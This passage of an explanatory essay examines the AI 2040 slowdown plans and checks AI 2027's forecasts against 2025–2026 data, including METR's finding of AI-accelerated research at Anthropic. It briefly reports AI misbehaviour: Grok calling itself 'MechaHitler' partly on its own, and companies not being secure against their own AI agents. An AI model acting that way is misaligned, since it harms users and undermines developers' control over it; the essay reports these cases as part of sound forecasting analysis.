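| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% in a year |
| Mid-2030s | Governments pause AI at a level that beats top human experts |
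| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | People hand the most important powers to AIs |

Yearly chapters suit a story in which governments have slowed research, but the story's economy changes much faster than its research. A reader of the project's *AI 2040* announcement noticed a footnote saying that world GDP would grow by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, presumably a slip for 200-fold. Growing 200-fold in ten years requires average growth of 70% a year, which fits the 85% for 2032–33 and the story's limit of one doubling a year.

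Krier didn't believe growth would reach even 50% in 2032. He thought the story moved too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that companies can legally and reliably use for nearly all work. Slower growth wouldn't affect the case for inspecting data centres, but it would make the citizen's dividend much harder to afford, and the dividend is one reason voters in the story put up with losing their jobs.

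### The other four plans

*AI 2040* branches when a president chooses among five plans. This is a more useful branch point than the committee vote in *AI 2027* because readers know who decides and what the options are.

| Plan | What America does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
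| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts AI development down |

Kokotajlo said in the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post that the stories for the alternatives are less detailed and trail off without a definite outcome, which makes the comparison uneven. The draft of Plan A had a serious gap until its authors added a verification programme. Nobody spent a year looking for similar fixes to Plan B, so readers can't tell whether it looks worse because it is a worse plan or because less work went into it. The project seems aware of this, as Larsen asked other people the day after publication to write equally detailed stories about rival plans.

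The authors are sympathetic to Plan S, and one of them wrote in the same comments that it might be better than Plan A. They still recommend Plan A because they think a total shutdown would be hard to get people to accept and would eventually collapse.

A reader of the announcement thought it overlooked an obvious option, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that by 2028 AI could be the biggest issue in the election and the companies deeply unpopular, and that the candidate with the simplest answer would win. Few answers would be simpler than nationalisation. This is a good objection to a story in which a president chooses a complicated treaty and leaves the companies in private hands.

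### How long can the deal last?

*AI 2040* has more than a dozen supplements. Many of them assess whether a policy could work, whereas those for *AI 2027* mostly supported predictions about AI itself. The newer supplements estimate how many chips a cheating country could hide, how fast the economy would grow and how much computing power the world would have, and they propose methods for verification and for sharing out space. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

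The estimate of hidden chips has the most influence on the plot. The supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, if both countries are competent, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving America clear proof. Alexander's figure of 98.5% of chips located leaves 1.5% hidden, just above the top of that range.

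At the start of 2029, the story's world has about 200 million H100 equivalents, so 1.5% would be 3 million. But in the branch where China cheats, the secret project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%. One reader worked out that this project would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it would take so long when the deal begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. An author replied that computing power drives progress and about half of the world's 200 million chips had been going to AI research. The secret project's 500,000 chips are a two-hundredth of that half.

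If research speed were proportional to computing power, a year of work would take the project 200 years. Finishing in 2044 means taking about 14 years from the start of the pause in 2030, and 14 is roughly the square root of 200. If the same rule holds for larger projects, the time falls quickly as the number of hidden chips rises:

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Share of the world's total | Years needed | Finishes |
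|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 2044 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 2038 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 | 2036 |

The middle row is the supplement's median before allowing for the chance that the project is caught. The calculation is crude, since the project might gain more than this from published algorithms or from its own AIs. But it suggests that the deal could safely last until 2040 only if China hides fewer chips than the median, or if inspectors find the project after it has started. Alexander pairs the 1.5% with a delay of more than a decade. Either the authors' model slows a small project more than a square root would, or he has combined a cautious share with a less cautious delay.

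The authors think inspectors would probably find a project of that size. They also expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make people very confident that no secret project exists. The plan depends on this. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but nobody could safely extend it while a hidden project was catching up.

Alexander gives two other reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as the last nuclear treaty between America and Russia did. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors will have too many places to check.

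### Would both countries sign?

Many critics found the politics implausible. Krier called the plan "deeply naive" and complained that the authors' case for why China would agree amounts to claiming that the plan solves every problem. The authors replied that China would sign because its present position is terrible, and that it would realise this as America stayed ahead.

The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will stay behind. America leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not feel they need one of the most invasive treaties in history to save them. Kokotajlo conceded in the comments that if China catches up, the argument that it would want a deal is much weaker, but added that America would then have more reason to want one.

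This is only a partial answer, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time. Other commentators quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expect China to insist on equality and America to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there may be no terms both would accept. The survey replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until there was enough pressure to sign them. That is true, but it doesn't help us judge whether this treaty would be one of those or one of the many that never happened.

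The blog post's best objection is that the story describes how each country could destroy the other's computers but not how the two would settle a disagreement first. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the story's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and after they threaten and yell at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

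Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can detect a missile launch by radar and knows that the other can too. The equivalent warning in *AI 2040* would come from experts, who often disagree about whether an AI is dangerous. A government might therefore destroy its rival's data centres in response to a false alarm, or use a supposed AI danger as an excuse to do so because its own economy depends less on chips. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to propose, and that even a fairly unstructured deal would be better than the present situation. His answer doesn't really address the danger of a false alarm.

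Others worried about governments spying on their own citizens. According to the blog post, AI services that keep no record of what customers ask could run on at most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide under the plan, while those without any such protection could use up to 100 billion. The author Ramez Naam thought the plan violated the spirit of the constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Kokotajlo replied to the blog post that Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D.

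### Too weak to work

Other critics wanted a stricter plan. Under Plan A, companies must publish their research, and governments try to ensure that most progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. One commenter on the launch post feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe.

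Another commenter proposed reversing Plan A by letting algorithms improve while tightly limiting the supply of chips. One of Plan A's authors considered this one of about five plans that could compete with theirs. It would avoid a problem that the researcher Tom Davidson raised, which is that Plan A builds up a huge stock of chips that companies could use for a much faster race if the deal collapsed. Plan A's solution is for countries to destroy the new data centres if that happens, so Plan A would have to work best just when cooperation had failed.

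Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that Plan A would succeed as written, because he thought people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. But he called it the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, and thought trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to move to Plan S. Kokotajlo himself sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

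### A minimum standard

Of Kokotajlo's justifications, Alexander best remembers that the plan is "supposed to be a floor". When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. The authors likewise asked critics to compare the plan with the best existing alternative instead of a pleasant future without hard choices.

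This is a fair standard for someone who agrees that superintelligence is close and offers a different way to handle it. It is much less fair to someone like the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and found the scenario implausible. Buterin wasn't sure which side was right. He suggested that both agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown.

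The standard also leaves out the chance of adoption. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 55% by default and 15% under Plan A. If campaigning for the plan gives it a 10% chance of adoption, the campaign cuts the risk by four percentage points on average. A modest law that would cut the risk by only eight points, but has a 60% chance of passing, cuts it by almost five on average. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan and is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has a reasonable reply. He thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, so campaigning for the whole plan could also bring about something smaller.

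By the end of July, less than three weeks after publication, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of events. He told the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. In August the project published tentative proposals for domestic rules.

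## 2026: checking the numbers as their dates arrive

By 2026 readers could start checking *AI 2027* against events. *AI 2027* had committed itself to numbers for benchmark scores, money, computing power, electricity and the speed of research. These are some of the ones that fell due first:

| Measure | Figure in the scenario | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% | Mid-2025 |
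| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion | June 2025 |
| Its annualised revenue | $18 billion | End of 2025 |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research | 1.5 times | Early 2026 |
| OpenBrain's revenue for the year | $35 billion | 2026 |
| OpenBrain's spending on compute for the year | $40 billion | 2026 |
| Cost of the compute OpenBrain has in use | $200 billion | 2026 |
| OpenBrain's peak power use | 6 gigawatts | 2026 |
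| Share of American power capacity that goes to AI | 2.5% | 2026 |

Together, these figures describe a company that spends $5 billion more on compute in 2026 than it earns and uses about a sixth of the 38 gigawatts that AI needs worldwide.

Some of these numbers are easy to check. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, and companies or their investors usually reveal revenue figures. Compute is harder to check because AI companies rarely disclose how much they used to train a model. The research speed-up is harder still, because a company would have to know how fast its research would have gone without AI, and no company has run an experiment on itself to find out.

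The scenario's descriptions vary just as much. "Many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows" could hardly have turned out false. *AI 2027* also predicted that no chatbot would misbehave as badly in ordinary use as some had in 2023 and 2024. A footnote excluded cases where users had encouraged the misbehavior. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly on its own, and the authors couldn't say how much that counted against them. Claims about alignment may be impossible to grade for now. One reader of the authors' grading pointed out that nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

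### The authors mark their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grading in February 2026, using results up to the end of 2025. Their method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the forecast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. They call this relative speed the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means events are exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as forecast.

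A simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the time it takes to reach some level in the scenario by the time it takes in reality. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. The leading company in the story is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later, and OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. The pace is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or roughly a third. Valuations jump when investors agree on a new price, so a single deal signed a few months earlier would have raised the result sharply.

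Across all the numerical predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and when they included this in their model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

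The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about compute, where events mostly kept pace with the forecast. Weighting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors grouped the predictions into categories and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%.

Suppose the seven compute predictions have a pace of 95%, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 55%. The mean of all fifteen predictions is then 74%, but the mean of the five category averages is 63%.

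The authors have a good reason for preferring categories. They were mainly unsure what AI could do with compute, rather than how much of it companies would have, so seven predictions about chips shouldn't count for nearly half of the grade. They are also more credible for choosing the average that made their own scenario look worse.

### Two misses

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix 500 real problems in software written in Python. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain.

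The other miss was on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Uplift in AI research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated how high it was in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the story.

This makes the pace of progress a poor measure of uplift. Suppose a forecast had AI speeding up research by 10% at the start of the year and 25% at the end. If the true figures were 2% and 10%, AI's contribution grew fivefold, more than the predicted 2.5-fold. But the measured pace would be zero, because uplift ended the year at the level where the forecast began.

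The grade for progress on METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Progress up to the end of 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had posted on social media, which contained an error. Someone who had seen only that curve would reasonably conclude that AI progress was about a third slower than forecast.

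OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The authors also thought most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were about right. AI agents that book trips and order food existed but few people used them, while the use of coding agents grew quickly. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year at its current rate. The scenario had also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Not many people seemed to use them that way, but the authors gave themselves credit because they thought the "spirit" of the prediction was correct.

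### From 65% to 75%

In July 2026 the authors added a note that newer data put the pace closer to 75%. In a fuller regrading in August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method.

Some of the difference arose because they graded a different set of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because these were old. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would tend to raise the average, while dropping compute predictions that had mostly come true would tend to lower it. They also skipped the prediction for DeepCent's compute because they had too little data. This is a sensible way to track where AI is now, but it means that the 65% and the 75% aren't directly comparable.

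The forecast of public concern had become their biggest error. In the story, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem by October 2027. In the survey the authors were following, only about 0.6% named computers or technology in late 2025, and the share still hadn't risen by August 2026. To get from 0.6% to 20% on time, it would have had to double about every four and a half months from the end of 2025. The authors suspected that they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed to be on people's minds much more than a year before. That may be true, but a forecaster who replaces poor measures has to be careful not to replace only the ones they missed on.

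Other grades required interpretation. OpenBrain's security in mid-2026 is meant to keep out top criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The scale the authors used has no entry for a company's own AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't secure against theirs, so the authors thought neither company deserved that security rating. The companies look better if they are judged only on whether someone could steal a model's weights.

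The grading changed the forecasts slightly. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast a month earlier because of this.

### Other people's checks

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, a delay it called "weeks, not months". But the scenario had taken six months to cover five, a pace of 83%, which is similar to the authors' later figures. At that pace, an event 21 months into the scenario would come four months late. The post also warned that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

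In April 2026, someone who works on bringing AI into businesses in Hamburg published *AI 2027 Tracker* on LessWrong, after following 53 of AI 2027's predictions for about a year. Each prediction has its own page, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and the author approves each status change.

| Status | Predictions |
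|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows contain 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. That share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the 13 labeled "emerging" as well. The result therefore depends most on how the emerging predictions are counted, and the label doesn't make clear whether they are on track. The author wrote that most capability predictions were running late, yet listed only four predictions as behind.

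The *AI 2027 Tracker* post claims that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, a skill it picked up from training in coding and reasoning. *AI 2027* gives Agent-2 comparable hacking skills in early 2027, so the tracker counts this as about a year early. But finding software flaws is itself a capability, so it is simpler to say that AI improved at hacking faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and at one coding benchmark more slowly.

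A survey of forecasters points the same way. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, had 421 people predict how AI would do in 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
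|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

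The survey didn't test *AI 2027* itself, but respondents who shared much of its outlook also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. This suggests that the SWE-bench error was common, rather than a result of writing a story. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain the error. Between 5% and 10% of the test's questions are probably faulty, and all the models Epoch had tried had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have needed to solve nearly all of those to score 85%.

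The respondents' error on revenue came partly from an outdated starting figure. The survey listed the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

None of these checks is fully independent. The tracker uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as a reference point, and Lifland commented on Epoch's article before it came out. The outsiders' one advantage was that the survey fixed its questions before anyone knew the answers.

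### Revenue and compute in 2026

The scenario's $35 billion is revenue for the whole of 2026, whereas news reports usually give annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its present rate. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an assessment of a different AI forecast, puts annualised revenue in spring 2026 at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to $20 billion for Anthropic. Both figures are well below $35 billion, but both companies were growing fast.

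If OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to $25 billion at the end of March and kept growing at that rate, the company would take in about $32 billion over the year. Anthropic started lower and grew faster. In August the AI Futures Project's forecasters assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. If Anthropic's annualized revenue was $20 billion at the end of March and grew at a sixfold yearly rate from there, it would take in about $35 billion in 2026. The scenario's figure was therefore a good one, and may prove too low.

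In February, the authors judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. They thought no company had yet trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but stressed that they were very unsure of this. In the story, Agent-0 and then Agent-1 set new records for training compute in 2025. The figures for spending and power in 2026 cover the whole year, so nobody can grade them properly until companies have reported it.

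### November 2026: ahead of the scenario

All these checks found that events were somewhat behind the *AI 2027* timeline. Then on 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A small METR team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing staff and looking at internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

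The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, and says other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

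METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure to compare Anthropic with the scenario in *AI 2027*, and concluded that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

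Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and bigger training runs. If each normally contributes half, doubling overall progress means finding better algorithms three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute stays on trend, going three times as fast takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra allowed for some uncertainty and put the increase in labour at four to nine times.

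New ideas also get harder to find, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess was that Anthropic would need a tenfold speed-up today. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast.

The five-month lead is uncertain. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so overall progress of 1.7 times corresponds to an AI R&D progress multiplier of 2.4. In the story, the multiplier is 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 in January 2027, so real progress would be only a month or two ahead of the story. The longer lead makes sense if part of each speed-up in the story goes to offsetting the growing difficulty of research, as Cotra describes. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same 80% share would give a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would put real progress behind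 the story again.

### A result the model had nearly ruled out

Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had published probabilities for this kind of acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026.

A surprise like this can mean that either the model or the new estimate is wrong. Suppose someone accepted the 4% chance that the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and thought METR was ten times as likely to report such a result if that was true as if it was false. They should then raise the chance to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues went much further, concluding that the model was probably wrong. They suggested several possible causes but called the analysis highly preliminary.

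In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They also called for the industry to pause or slow down, because they didn't think companies were on track to align such a system.

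They based the new dates on several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AIs' skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
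| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-accelerating software progress | During 2027 |
| Run the old model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method discards nearly all of the old model's runs, and the few that remain tend to be those where AI is already good at research. Requiring the runs to also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 gives a later date. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so they will all be wrong if those data are misleading. The authors also wrote the post in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

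### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In late November, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were reacting too strongly.

One of his objections is that METR had found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain much of the acceleration, but hadn't ruled out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

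This would explain much of METR's result, but not all of it. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5, roughly the overall pace the scenario's rule gives for the end of 2026. If Tadepalli is right about compute, reality could be on schedule instead of five months ahead. The cause of the speedup also affects what happens next, because AI that speeds up research can lead to better AI, while a company can't increase the share of its chips used for experiments indefinitely.

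Tadepalli also doubted the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. In his earlier explainer, he had assumed that AI made researchers seven times as fast. He now pointed out that, if this were true, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he thought that few researchers there would accept that. The 98% figure fits a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Under that rule, it takes 49 times as many people to go seven times as fast, so a company with the AI could match its old speed with about 2% of its staff.

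OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, and Tadepalli calculated that it would raise overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable model, and the comparison leaves out any speed-up it had provided. The survey also covered a different company. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be higher than the survey implied but still well below seven.

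Google DeepMind's progress was another reason for doubt. Its best public model had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but by November its new Gemini models were competing with them. Tadepalli argued that if having the best internal AI were now decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He conceded that it might still trail on internal models. It may also have made up for weaker AI with more compute, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

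Tadepalli's remaining objection applies only to the most dramatic forecast, the 35% to 65% chance of AIs that beat experts at nearly everything. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that this speedup will happen, but they doubt that an AI which excels at AI research will quickly master everything else, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Tadepalli is right that METR's report contains no evidence about how quickly that would happen. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't depend on mastery of other fields.

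The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but thought many of them were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months.

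### Behind on most measures, ahead on one

The same scenario could be judged too fast in August and too slow in November partly because most of the earlier grades measure how far AI had got, while METR measured how fast it was moving. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI progress would have covered just under six months of the story in the nine months to the end of 2025. If progress then ran 1.2 times as fast as the story for the next ten months, it would still have been about a month behind at the start of November.

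The speed-up from AI also seems to have grown very quickly. The forecasters thought a speed-up of 1.2 times was plausible for May 2026, which is close to what the scenario implies for early 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three and a half months. A grading based mostly on data from the first half of the year would have missed most of this growth.

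But the authors also changed how much they trusted the evidence on uplift. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding uplift at about four times. In August, Kokotajlo used a figure of two, partly because he thought employees tend to overestimate it. In that month's grading, uplift was much further behind the scenario than most other measures. If the staff's estimate was more accurate than he assumed, progress was already closer to the scenario than the August grade suggested.

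The other measures don't have to rise with research speed. AI can make Anthropic's researchers much faster without raising a coding score that is already close to its ceiling or making voters rank technology above the cost of living. *AI 2027* puts all of these on a single trend, so they rise together. The next point on that trend is January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic research. Under the scenario's rule, that would double the pace of overall progress, which is slightly more than the speedup METR measured at Anthropic from all causes combined.
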